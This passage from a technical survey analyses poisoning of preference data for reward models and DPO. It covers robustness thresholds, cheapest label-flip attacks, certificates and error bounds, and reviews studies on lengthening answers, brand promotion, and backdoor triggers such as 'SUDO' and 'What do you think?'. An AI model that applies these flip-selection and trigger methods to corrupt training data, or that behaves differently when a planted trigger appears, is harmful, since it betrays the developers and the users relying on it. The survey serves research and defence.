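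Suppose 20 of 100,000 comparisons have |z·v| = 1 and the rest have 0.0001. The 20 are only 0.02% of the comparisons but make up two thirds of the total |z·v|, so an attacker who controls them defeats the guarantee for L1 regression (own calculation). A weighted local poison rate, which measures the corrupted share of |z·v|, is therefore a better guide for a language model's features than a simple count of corrupted comparisons.

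For a list of scores, counting edges and weighing them by |uᵢ − uⱼ| lead to the same condition (own derivation). The sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over a set of edges is a weighted total of cuts, one for each level at which we can divide the items. If clean edges have the majority across every cut, they also have the larger total in every direction. With exact labels, L1 regression on the log-odds therefore recovers a list of scores efficiently, up to the identifiability threshold. Agarwal and colleagues prove a much lower tolerance for their algorithm, but their guarantee covers a limited number of votes, which this argument doesn't. With general features, there is still a gap between what is identifiable and what L1 regression can find, even when labels are exact.

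Karmalkar and Price assume that the attacker changes only the responses, and they warn that L1 regression is not robust to corrupted features. Their threshold therefore applies to label changes but not to data injection, where an attacker can choose comparisons with large feature differences.

### What remains when one direction fails

In a comparison graph, losing the majority across one cut makes it unclear how the two groups compare but leaves the order within each group intact. Halder and colleagues generalize this. In one of their examples, three measurements record one quantity and two record another. Corrupting a single measurement can make the second quantity ambiguous, but a majority vote still recovers the first.

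For a linear reward, their theorem identifies which score gaps can be recovered when an attacker corrupts up to B comparisons. A direction is ambiguous if at most 2B comparisons inform it. The score gap between two new responses is always recoverable if and only if their feature difference is perpendicular to every ambiguous direction. If only a rare feature's weight is ambiguous, the gap is recoverable for any pair of responses that don't differ in that feature, whichever prompts they come from. The theorem covers what a suitable method could recover, but ordinary maximum likelihood can still spread an error in the rare feature's weight to other weights.

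Halder and colleagues prove that when features are drawn at random from a normal distribution, recovery goes from complete to none once the number of corruptions passes about (N − d)/2. Real feature differences are more uneven, so we should expect partial recovery to be common.

Checking the condition is harder for features than for graphs. When an attacker has a fixed total budget, the weakest point of a graph is its smallest cut, which standard algorithms find quickly. Halder and colleagues prove that computing the recoverable part is NP-hard for arbitrary measurements, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. Some special cases are easy. If each comparison isolates one feature, for example, a weight is recoverable when more than 2B comparisons involve it.

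### The cheapest flips for a chosen reward

The majority condition describes what the best possible method could recover. Developers usually use maximum likelihood, which has no such threshold, so every flip moves the result a little. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who is an annotator and can only flip labels. They ask how many flips the attacker needs to make maximum-likelihood training produce a particular reward.

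Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the N feature differences, and let p be the vector of N label probabilities. With fixed features, the fitted reward depends on the labels only through Φp, which has just d entries. Two sets of labels with the same Φp produce the same reward, even if one contains many more flips. If only one feature matters, flipping one pair that differs by 3 in that feature has the same effect as flipping three pairs that differ by 1 (own example).

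The attacker chooses labels that minimise the total change in p while setting Φp to the desired value and keeping every probability between 0 and 1. Kusaka and colleagues show that this is a convex problem, which standard methods solve reliably. Yang and colleagues search for individual flips, which is hard because each label either flips or doesn't. Kusaka and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting probabilities change continuously, as if many annotators had judged each pair.

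Their bounds use the row space of Φ, the set of label changes that training can register. Let Δ be the change in labels that an existing attack makes, and PΔ its projection onto the row space. The part of Δ outside the row space has no effect on the fitted reward. The cheapest equivalent attack costs at least

(the squared length of PΔ) / (the largest entry of PΔ, ignoring signs).

The row space has at most d dimensions, while Δ has N entries, so projecting randomly chosen flips onto the row space keeps only about d/N of their squared length (own calculation). An attack that favours one kind of response keeps more of it, because its flips point in a direction the features can represent.

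In simulations with random features, savings appeared once N was more than about five times d. The savings grew in proportion to dataset size when the original attack flipped 10% of labels at random, but more slowly when it was aimed at one feature. With only one annotation per pair, rounding the probabilities back to whole labels reduced the attack's effect by about a tenth if the dataset was large enough.

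Kusaka and colleagues then tried the method on language models that they trained in full with DPO, so the features could change. They began with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to encourage longer answers, and computed the cheaper version from each model's initial features. The table gives the increase in average answer length over a model trained on clean labels (the ratios of N to d are own calculations):

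| Dataset and model | N/d | Reduction in flips | Length increase, full attack | Length increase, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
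| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving in flips rises with N/d in every row, as the theory predicts. However, the smaller attack did not always match the full attack's effect on answer length. In the last row, it used 30% fewer flips but had only half the effect. For the two Llama models on HH-RLHF, the full attack's results have standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points, which are too large to show whether the smaller attack was weaker. Dropping the same number of flips at random would be a useful control, since a slightly smaller attack might work about as well without any optimisation.

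On a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, the attacker could not achieve the same result by flipping fewer labels. The researchers set aside a fifth of its 3,820 comparisons for testing, which left 3,056 for training, just below the 3,072 features of the smallest model. When the feature differences are independent and no more numerous than the features, no two sets of labels have the same Φp, so the attacker has no smaller set of flips to substitute. But correct comparisons can't offset a false one either, because each comparison is the only one that informs some direction. Redundant data help a robust method correct errors, but they also give an attacker a choice of which labels to flip.

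### More features, or features that change

Kusaka and colleagues prove that richer fixed features never lower the attacker's minimum cost, and can raise it, because they add equations the attacker must satisfy. The result applies when both feature sets can express the target reward and the larger set reflects every label change that the smaller one does.

This result is compatible with the majority condition, which allows fewer corruptions as d grows, because the two concern attackers with different goals. An attacker who wants exactly one reward function has to keep all the other weights at chosen values, which is harder with more features. An attacker who only wants to prevent recovery of the true reward needs one weak direction, and extra features can create one. A larger feature vector is therefore not a general defence.

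Trainable features can reduce the amount of poisoning an attack needs. In Kusaka and colleagues' worst case, the network can learn features that encode only the target reward. The d equations then reduce to one, which can take much less poisoning to satisfy. However, they prove only that the target would be among the best fits to the poisoned data. Other rewards could fit equally well, and training might produce one of them instead. Kusaka and colleagues call this worst case conservative and suggest studying networks whose features can change only by a limited amount.

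### Proving that a small attack must fail

A defender wants the opposite guarantee, that no attack of a given size can reach its target. Yang and colleagues provide two such guarantees for DPO with fixed features. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target, and let |g| be its length. To reach the target exactly, the flips must cancel g. If feature vectors have length at most 1, each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, where β is the strength of DPO's penalty. The attacker therefore needs at least |g|/(2β) flips.

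This simple bound assumes that all the flips push in the same direction. The two certificates take account of the directions the data actually offer. Let ℓ be the length of the largest shift from any one flip, and let μ be the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between the shifts from two different flips. No attack with at most B flips can bring the gradient at the target within ε of zero if

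(|g| − ε)² > ℓ² [B + μB(B − 1)], with |g| larger than ε.

If all the shifts are perpendicular, μ is 0 and the combined push grows only as √B. If two of them are parallel, μ is 1 and the certificate's upper bound on the push grows as B. With ℓ = 1, the upper bound for ten flips is 5.8 when μ is 0.263 and 9.1 when μ is 0.807 (own calculation). Yang and colleagues measured these two coherences on subsets of Stanford Human Preferences, the lower on a subset they selected for its variety and the higher on a random subset.

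Since μ depends on the most similar pair, two near-duplicate comparisons anywhere in the data are enough to bring it close to 1. The other certificate avoids this problem by using the whole matrix of shifts. It rules out an attack if

|g| − ε > β√(B · N · s),

where s is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix S (own restatement). The largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction that the data cover most heavily, where many flips can reinforce each other. Identifiability, by contrast, depends on the directions that the data cover least.

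Both certificates apply to one target at a time, so they don't show that every harmful target is out of reach. Failing them doesn't prove that an attack exists. They rule out a small gradient at the target, which doesn't by itself rule out a trained θ close to the target. If the loss's curvature never exceeds c in any direction, a gradient longer than ε keeps the trained θ at least ε/c from the target (own derivation).

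The experiments on real preferences were small. Besides the test with 50 comparisons and seven planted flips, Yang and colleagues ran one with 401 comparisons and ten planted flips. Both used 768 features from DistilBERT, a small language model, which they kept frozen. Their guarantee that a simple search would find the planted flips covered only one flip on the random subset and two on the more varied one. The search worked beyond those limits, and worked better on the varied subset, but no theorem explained its success there.

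The retrained policies stayed about as close to the target when the search picked the wrong flips as when it picked the right ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data. Both tests had fewer comparisons than features, but the savings that Kusaka and colleagues found require several times more comparisons than features. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how tight the certificates would be on a full preference dataset.

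### An error bound for k-way data

Identifiability assumes exact probabilities, but a developer has a limited number of rankings. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted reward in this case, using the same covariance matrix. Suppose M honest annotators each rank k responses under the Plackett–Luce model, and S averages zzᵀ over all the pairs in all the rankings. If D is the fitted θ minus the true one, full breaking satisfies

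√(DᵀSD) ≤ c · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²M)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, for a constant c. This form assumes that the differences span the feature space, and otherwise the bound needs a small regularisation term. The left side is the typical error in a score gap, averaged over pairs like those in the data. The bound for the Plackett–Luce fit has an extra factor of k² and a smaller γ.

The factor γ measures how flat the logistic function can become:

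γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LR) + e^(−2LR)),

where L is the greatest length of a feature vector and R the greatest length allowed for θ. If LR is 3, so that scores lie between −3 and 3, then 1/γ is about 405 (own calculation). The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the error depends on the data than for predicting its size.

The error in a single direction can be much larger than the average. If a feature differs by 1 in a share s of the pairs and is uncorrelated with the other features, the bound on its weight is 1/√s times the bound above (own derivation). For a feature that differs in 0.02% of the pairs, this factor is about 71.

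The proof also extends to false rankings (own derivation). If an attacker replaces B of the M rankings, the extra error on the left side is at most √(B/M)/γ. For an isolated feature, the extra error in its weight is at most ρ/γ, where ρ is its local poison rate measured in pairs. These two errors can differ greatly in size for the same attack. For example, an error of 5 in the weight of a feature that differs in 0.02% of pairs adds about 0.07 to the typical error in a score gap, so a developer who checks average accuracy is unlikely to notice it.

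Poorly covered directions can cause harm even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. They avoid the problem by scoring each response at the low end of its range of plausible rewards, which penalises features that the data rarely cover. They also suggest that developers who can collect more labels choose pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover poorly. Honest labels on these pairs also lower the local poison rate where an attacker can most easily raise it.

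## What does an attacker try to make a reward function do?

Someone attacking a list of scores usually wants one item at the top, or the whole list in a certain order. An attacker targeting a reward model instead wants it to favour a property, such as length or praise for a product, in responses to future prompts. Many different reward functions would serve that purpose equally well. The attack only matters, though, if it also changes the language model trained on the reward model's scores. In one experiment, changing the language model took ten times as much poisoned data as misleading the reward model.

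### Putting one item on top

Ma and colleagues describe the aim of promoting an item as a set of acceptable scores. If the attacker wants item t to win, any list u will do as long as uₜ ≥ uᵢ for every other item i. The attacker picks one acceptable list u† and looks for the smallest change in the votes that produces it:

minimise ½|w − w*|², subject to: the ranking method turns w into u†.

Here w* holds the original number of votes for each item over each other item, and w holds the corrupted numbers.

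HodgeRank, one of the two methods they attack, treats every vote for i over j as a measurement that i's score is one point higher than j's. It chooses the scores with the smallest total squared error. Leaving out a small penalty, those scores satisfy one equation for each item i:

Σⱼ [(wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ) − (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)] = 0.

The organisers solve for u given w, while the attacker starts with the desired u and solves for w, which is also manageable because the equations are linear in w. Ma and colleagues set the target by reassigning the original scores in the new order. They prove that an attacker who can change all the votes can make HodgeRank return exactly those scores, provided the problem has a solution. They don't limit the number of changes, so the theorem doesn't give a threshold like those for identifiability.

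Suppose A beat B in 60 of 100 votes, which gives a gap of 0.2 (own calculation). The smallest change that swaps the two scores removes about 23 of A's votes and adds about 15 for B. An attacker who only wants B ahead can flip 11 votes, so aiming for exact scores means changing more votes than necessary.

Attacking Rank Centrality requires a different approach because the votes affect the scores through a random walk. The attacker designs a walk that spends the desired share of its time at each item, then works out which votes would produce it. Ma and colleagues construct both a reversible version, in which the walk passes from i to j as often as from j to i, and an irreversible version without that constraint.

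They tested the attacks on about 653,000 comparisons derived from the ballots of a 2002 Irish election with 14 candidates. For all four candidates they tried to promote, the attack on HodgeRank and the reversible attack on Rank Centrality reproduced the entire target order. Both worked even when the attacker could change only some of the votes or knew only the original order. The irreversible attack failed, leaving the promoted candidate in third or fourth place.

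A second dataset had 30 photographs of people that volunteers had compared by age. When the attacker had full information, the attack on HodgeRank put the chosen photograph first every time, but it did poorly at imposing a whole order, with only 58% to 67% of pairs ending up as intended (own calculation from the reported rank correlations).

### Favouring a property on future prompts

With n items, promoting one of them means satisfying n − 1 inequalities between known scores. For a reward model, the aim is an average over prompts that the attacker will mostly never see (own formulation):

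minimise the number of corrupted comparisons, subject to: P(the response has the property) ≥ τ, averaged over future prompts.

The probability refers to the language model after training, and τ is the success rate the attacker wants. Most attackers would also want accuracy on honest held-out comparisons to hardly change, so that developers don't notice. The attacker has to rely on shared parameters to carry the effect of the false labels to new prompts.

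The condition concerns the language model's behaviour, which leaves the attacker some freedom in choosing the reward. As Rafailov and colleagues showed, adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy under the usual training goal unchanged. Since that policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), two rewards with the same best policy can also differ only by such an amount. A target policy π† is therefore optimal for exactly the rewards

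r(x, y) = β log[π†(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x),

with any function c. This freedom doesn't reduce the number of labels an attacker has to corrupt, since c(x) also cancels from every comparison between responses to the same prompt. It does mean that a poisoned reward model can give very different scores from a clean one without any effect on the best policy.

The attacker has even more freedom if the training objective has no penalty for moving away from π_ref. The best policy then always gives the highest-scoring response, so the attacker only has to make the response they want score highest for each prompt, by any margin.

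However, the model must be able to represent at least one of the acceptable rewards. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* guarantees that an attacker can reach a target when a linear reward can express it, and leaves the question open for general models. For instance, if no feature responds to brand names, data can teach a linear reward to favour a brand only through other features that correlate with the brand.

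An attacker may want a reward function to favor harmful responses only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Suppose a linear reward has one feature for a harmful response and another for a prompt that contains the trigger (own example). The trigger feature has the same value for every response to a prompt, so its weight can't change which response is preferred. The attacker needs a third feature that is 1 only when the prompt has the trigger and the response is harmful. With a weight of −2 on harm and +5 on this third feature, a harmful response loses two points on ordinary prompts and gains three on prompts with the trigger. A neural network reads the prompt and response together, so it can learn such combinations.

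### Longer answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model write longer answers, which cost more to generate. They called the attack RankPoison and described it in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, whose final version appeared as *RLHFPoison* (2024).

The attacker is an annotator who can only flip labels. The attacker starts with pairs in which the preferred response is shorter. To limit damage to the model's safety, the attacker keeps only pairs whose two responses get similar scores from a clean reward model, then flips those with the largest difference in length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would rarely have a clean reward model.

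Researchers used RankPoison to flip the labels on 5% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, which mark the less harmful response, and trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words), and 73% of answers were longer than the clean model's. Flipping 5% of pairs chosen at random from the candidates gave an average of 74 tokens. Neither method worked with 1% of pairs flipped, and RankPoison needed at least 3%.

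The poisoned reward model gave the longer response a higher score in 50% of test pairs, compared with 42% for the clean model. The attack removed a bias toward shorter responses without creating one toward longer responses, but it still made the language model's answers 36% longer.

Length was also hard to separate from safety. Without the filter for similar scores, answers reached an average of 116 tokens, but 16.7% of them were harmful, compared with 9.9% with the filter and 7.4% for the clean model.

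### Praise for a brand

An attacker may instead want to promote or discredit something by name. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, chose six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to produce positive or negative mentions of each. They injected new comparisons of three kinds:

- a response with the desired mention beats an ordinary rejected response;
- the desired mention beats a mention with the opposite sentiment;
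- an ordinary rejected response beats a mention with the opposite sentiment.

The second and third kinds teach the reward model that sentiment matters as well as the name. Another language model wrote the mentions into existing responses, so the injected text closely resembled the honest data.

The researchers injected 3,500 comparisons into Stanford Human Preferences (1% of its size) and 2,000 into Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). They also added the desired responses to the examples that the language model first learned to imitate. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the language model had 11 billion. In each of three training rounds, the language model generated 32 responses per prompt and then trained on the one with the highest reward.

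The researchers counted an attack as successful if desired mentions increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the final top-ranked responses. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Positive mentions were much easier to produce, and appeared for at least 95% of test prompts for all six targets on Anthropic's data and four of the six on Stanford's.

In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model preferred a response with the desired mention to the original preferred response in at least 82.8% of pairs. The language model also had to produce some mentions for the reward model to select. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can poison only the reward model's data would need a target that the clean language model already mentions in more than about 5% of responses. In these attacks, the attacker had also poisoned 5.1% of the examples that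 the language model learned to imitate, so the 1% figure understates what the attack required.

### Obedience to a secret phrase

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to make a language model comply with any harmful request that ended in the word "SUDO" but otherwise stay safe. They used Anthropic's harmlessness data and LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In some of the pairs, they added the trigger to the prompt and reversed the label, so that the more harmful response was marked as preferred.

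The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the safer response a higher score:

| Poisoned pairs | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, reversed the reward model's preferences in most triggered pairs. But the trigger began to work on the language model only when the rate reached about 5%. A rate of 3% was enough if the researchers ran the last stage of training twice or poisoned only prompts about murder, though with murder prompts the effect was mostly limited to that topic.

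Part of the gap follows from the formula for the best policy (own calculation). Suppose the starting model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and the poisoned reward scores harmful responses higher than safe ones by a margin m. The odds of a harmful response are then multiplied by e^(m/β). If m equals β, harmful responses rise only to 2.7%, and reaching 50% takes a margin of 4.6β. A pair counts as reversed in the accuracy figures however small the margin. Rando and Tramèr did find that the margins on triggered prompts grew with the poison rate.

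The poison rate also had a second effect in their experiment because they reused the reward model's prompts to train the language model. A higher rate gave the language model more chances to produce harmful responses to triggered prompts and receive a high reward for them. If developers used the attacker's prompts only to train the reward model, the attack might need more poison or might fail.

Choosing the most harmful pairs worked about as well as choosing at random, probably because every triggered pair teaches the same new combination. The choice of trigger also made little difference, and even a single dollar sign misled the reward model. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary word, "How", as a trigger for longer answers, answers were longer than the clean model's on 70% of prompts that began with "How", but also on 54% of other prompts. A common word may make a less precise trigger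 because honest comparisons also contain it.

These attacks date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested on models that are small by current standards. More recent studies pursued similar aims with fewer flips. In 2025, Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of flips needed for a length attack, and in 2026 Shi and colleagues lowered a reward model's safety score by flipping 0.5% of its training pairs. Neither result establishes how much poisoned data it would take to change the behaviour of a much larger language model.

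### Enforcing a whole policy

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* considers a more ambitious attacker, who wants to control the language model's response probabilities on every prompt. The attacker adds B comparisons to N clean ones and succeeds if the trained policy is within a small distance of the attacker's target policy.

For a linear reward, the number needed depends on how hard the clean data pull away from the target parameters θ† (own derivation, which gives the same count as the paper). Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, including the penalty on large weights. The injected comparisons have to cancel g. A comparison with feature difference z pushes along z with strength 1/(1 + e^t), where t = θ†·z, so its push in the direction of θ† is proportional to

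t / (1 + e^t).

This peaks at 0.278, when t = 1.28. A larger feature difference has less effect because a model at the target would already assign the injected label a high probability. The attacker can cancel g with copies of a single well-chosen comparison, and needs about θ†·g / 0.278 of them when θ†·g is positive.

If feature vectors have length at most 1 and λ is the strength of the penalty, the paper's bound for single-turn prompts is

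B ≤ (λ|θ†|² + 2N|θ†|) / 0.278, rounded up.

For λ = 1 and |θ†| = 3, the bound is 33 comparisons with no clean data and about 215,000 with 10,000 clean comparisons (own calculation). The bound grows in proportion to N. That many comparisons are guaranteed to be enough, but the attacker may need far fewer.

The true number can also grow in proportion to N (own derivation). As with label flips, the attacker needs at least |g|/2 injected comparisons to reach θ† exactly, and |g| grows with N if the clean data consistently favour different parameters. For example, if the average clean gradient at the target has length 0.1, the attacker needs at least five injected comparisons for every 100 clean ones.

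A trigger can be an exception to this rule. Honest comparisons don't contain the phrase, so they don't affect the weight of the combined feature. If the attacker can vary that feature alone and leaves the other weights unchanged, only the penalty counteracts the attack, and the number of injected comparisons needn't grow with the clean dataset. Rando and Tramèr kept the size of their dataset fixed, so their results don't test this.

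For DPO, the paper also proves a lower bound. If D is the distance between the target parameters and the starting ones, the attacker needs at least about

λD² / 0.278 − N

comparisons, ignoring the permitted error. The paper concludes that DPO resists attack better than the two-stage recipe when the target is far from the starting model. But this bound falls as N grows. With λ = 1 and D = 10, it reaches zero at about 360 clean comparisons, so for preference datasets of the usual size it says nothing unless the penalty is strong or the target is very distant. The paper acknowledges this limit and argues that real targets often are distant.

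### Measuring success

An attacker who wants to promote one item in a list can simply check its final position, and one who wants a whole order can count the pairs that came out as intended. With a reward model, different measures can give very different impressions of the same attack. The table compares clean and poisoned models:

| Aim | Corrupted pairs | Held-out accuracy | Reward model prefers the target | Language model |
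|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 5% | 69.9% → 69.0% | 41.5% → 50.2% | 63 → 86 tokens |
| Named target, Stanford data | 1% | 72.6% → 72.7% | 64.7% → 89.8% | Positive mentions on at least 95% of prompts for 4 of 6 targets |
| Named target, Anthropic data | 4.6% | 71.8% → 71.8% | 22.2% → 87.8% | Positive mentions on at least 95% of prompts for 6 of 6 targets |
| Trigger phrase | 5% | 73.1% → 74.4% | 26.7% → 71.8% | Harmful answers after the trigger |

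Held-out accuracy hardly changed in any of these attacks. It shows how hard an attack is to detect, but not whether the attack worked. It doesn't always reveal even accidental damage. When Wang and colleagues flipped randomly chosen candidates, the reward model's accuracy on safety labels stayed at 69.9%, but the language model's share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%.

The reward model's preference for the target is the closest equivalent to a change of rank, and researchers can measure it without training a language model. But no single preference rate predicts whether an attack will succeed. A rate of 50% was enough to lengthen answers, while named targets usually needed 83%. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the reward model preferred the harmful response in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which was too little to change the language model.

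The most direct way to measure an attack is to compare the language model's behaviour with a clean model's on the same prompts. If the attack uses a trigger phrase, this means testing each prompt with and without the phrase. Average reward is a poor substitute, even when it comes from a clean reward model. After RankPoison, this average rose from 2.54 to 2.69 although more of the answers were harmful.

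Counting how often the target behaviour appears can also overstate an attack's practical success. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that some of their models mentioned the target in nearly every answer, even when it was irrelevant to the question. Those attacks scored highest, but users and developers would quickly notice a brand name in every reply.

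## Why do attacks succeed at poison rates far below the proven thresholds?

The main reason is that the rates have different denominators. The thresholds of 25% and 50% are shares of each item's comparisons or of the voters. A reported poison rate is usually a share of the whole dataset, most of which has little effect on what the attacker wants to change. Experiments support this explanation, although none measured it directly. Attacks also need less poison because honest preferences are often closely split and because the attacker needs only one change. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the standard way of fitting reward models.

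### Promoting a single response

The most extreme case comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Their attacker can flip a limited number of labels, but can't change any text, to promote or demote one target, which may be a response to a prompt, a robot's movement or a product review. They tried to promote the target that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest, which makes the task as hard as possible. A promotion succeeds to the extent that the target outscores other outcomes.

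They used two kinds of attack. The gradient method estimates how each label affects the target's score, much like the influence formula for a single flip, and flips the labels with the largest effects. The simpler method finds pairs in which the losing outcome closely resembles the target and flips their labels so that this outcome wins. Only the simpler method was practical for a language model, because the gradient method requires inverting a very large Hessian.

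The best promotion attacks gave these results:

| Data | Reward model | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness labels (PKU-SafeRLHF) | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | Small neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews | Small neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | Linear | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | Neural network | 10% | about 90% |
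| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | Neural network | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari video games | Neural network | 5% | nearly 50% |

The 0.3% rate in the first row is about 90 labels out of 30,000 pairs. Demotion also succeeded completely at that rate. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment once and the others five times. They attribute the result to repetition in the dataset, which covers a limited set of prompts and responses. Many pairs contain something close to the target, and flipping their labels raises the target's score too.

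The attack also affected a language model trained on the poisoned rewards. For a randomly chosen target, the model picked the target response less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped.

Demotion was sometimes much easier than promotion. In the Hopper task, flipping 1% of labels demoted the best movement almost every time. Attackers who saw only part of the data did somewhat worse, but their success fell slowly as they saw less of it.

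Wu and colleagues also tried four defences from other areas of machine learning. Two look for anomalous data, one discards the pairs the model fits worst, and one, ALIBI, randomises labels and then corrects for the noise statistically. They could run only three on the language model's data, and none had much effect on the 0.3% attack. ALIBI did better on the Amazon reviews. With 10% of labels flipped, it cut promotion success from 100% to about 60% and demotion success to about 40%.

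### The same poison in 22 models

A single dataset with many near-copies could be unrepresentative. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of language models, all trained with DPO. The 2025 ICML conference version covered 22 models and eight scenarios.

In four scenarios, the attacker wants the model to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration whenever the prompt ends with "What do you think?", and the poison makes up 3% of Anthropic's preference data. In the other four, the same trigger is meant to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions, and the poison makes up 5% of UltraFeedback.

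In the 2024 version, the trigger raised the frequency of the desired mention by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B, averaged over the four targets, but by only 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9B. Helpfulness scores fell by 21% to 58%, while honesty scores never fell by more than 12%.

Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to poisoning. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase in mentions rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, but in the Llama-2 family it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion.

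Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, their fit is

log f = 143r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of the mention and r the poisoned share of the data. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2 (own calculation). Across the three models and two targets they fitted, the factor ranges from 1.8 to 6.2.

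Their equation predicts that 0.1% poison raises the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%, and that it takes 3% poison to reach 4.5%. This is evidence against their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The equation is also only a rough guide at high poison rates, because for three of the six fits it predicts frequencies above 100% at 5% poison.

The damage spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. In one test, poisoned prompts contained "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025", and clean prompts contained 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for later years, at 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. Paraphrases of the trigger "What do you think?" worked less well than the original. The most effective of the six, "What are your thoughts?", lowered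 helpfulness by 19%, compared with 48% for the original wording.

### Counting only the comparisons that matter

Suppose an attacker flips 300 labels in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, for a poison rate of 0.3%. If only 400 comparisons bear on the target, and all the flips are among them, the local poison rate is 75%, well above any of the thresholds.

Lists of scores have the same property, since corrupting about 1% of all edges was enough to hide one item among 100. So the thresholds don't mean that an attacker must corrupt a quarter of the whole dataset.

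Measuring the poison rate against the whole dataset, rather than against only the relevant comparisons, can explain much more of the gap than the other explanations (own calculation). Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, the responses differ in a certain feature in only 400 of them, and that feature is unrelated to the others. Suppose also that honest annotators preferred the response with the feature in 320 of the 400. If the labels gave exact preference probabilities, the best possible method would withstand the corruption of up to 199 of these comparisons, which is nearly 50% of the relevant comparisons but only 0.2% of the dataset. With single votes and ordinary maximum likelihood, 120 flips, or 0.12% of the dataset, bring the feature's weight to zero. The change of denominator therefore lowers the rate from nearly 50% to 0.2%, and everything else lowers it only to 0.12%.

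A similar result holds in classification. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a method that picks the rule with the fewest training errors can be wrong on a share ε of all cases once the poison budget slightly exceeds ε/2. The attacker corrupts just over half of the cases in one small region. A budget of 0.3% can therefore cause errors on almost 0.6% of cases. Those errors would barely lower overall accuracy, but they could include every question about one medicine.

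The best experimental evidence comes from studies that hold the poison rate fixed and change which labels the attacker flips. Shi and colleagues found that flipping 0.5% of pairs chosen for their safety features cut a reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, while random flips had no effect. When they chose the pairs using an autoencoder that they hadn't fine-tuned on safety data, the same number of flips lowered the score only to 91.1. The dataset and training method were the same, so the choice of pairs must explain the difference. A theorem in *DPOison-VL* (2026), a study of DPO for models that process images and text, supports this explanation. It shows that, at a fixed budget, a poisoned pair's first-order effect depends on how well its gradient aligns with the gradient of the preference the attacker wants to reverse.

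Comparisons between triggers provide weaker evidence. Fu and colleagues tried several with the same model, target and poison rate. When the target was to make Llama-3-8B mention Tesla, "What do you think?" raised the frequency of mentions by 6 points and "please" by 7, but "energy saving mode" raised it by 94 and "SUDO" by 97. Honest prompts often contain everyday phrases, so honest comparisons can counteract the false ones, whereas few or none contain "energy saving mode". Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the emoticon ":)" raised the frequency by only 5 points and is probably less common in prompts than "think", which raised it by 57. Rando and Tramèr also found that the choice of trigger made little difference to their attack.

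The local poison rate in the 0.3% attack by Wu and colleagues is unknown. About 90 flips would be a majority if fewer than 180 pairs were relevant to the target. That is plausible because the attack flips the pairs closest to the target, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many similar pairs kept their honest labels.

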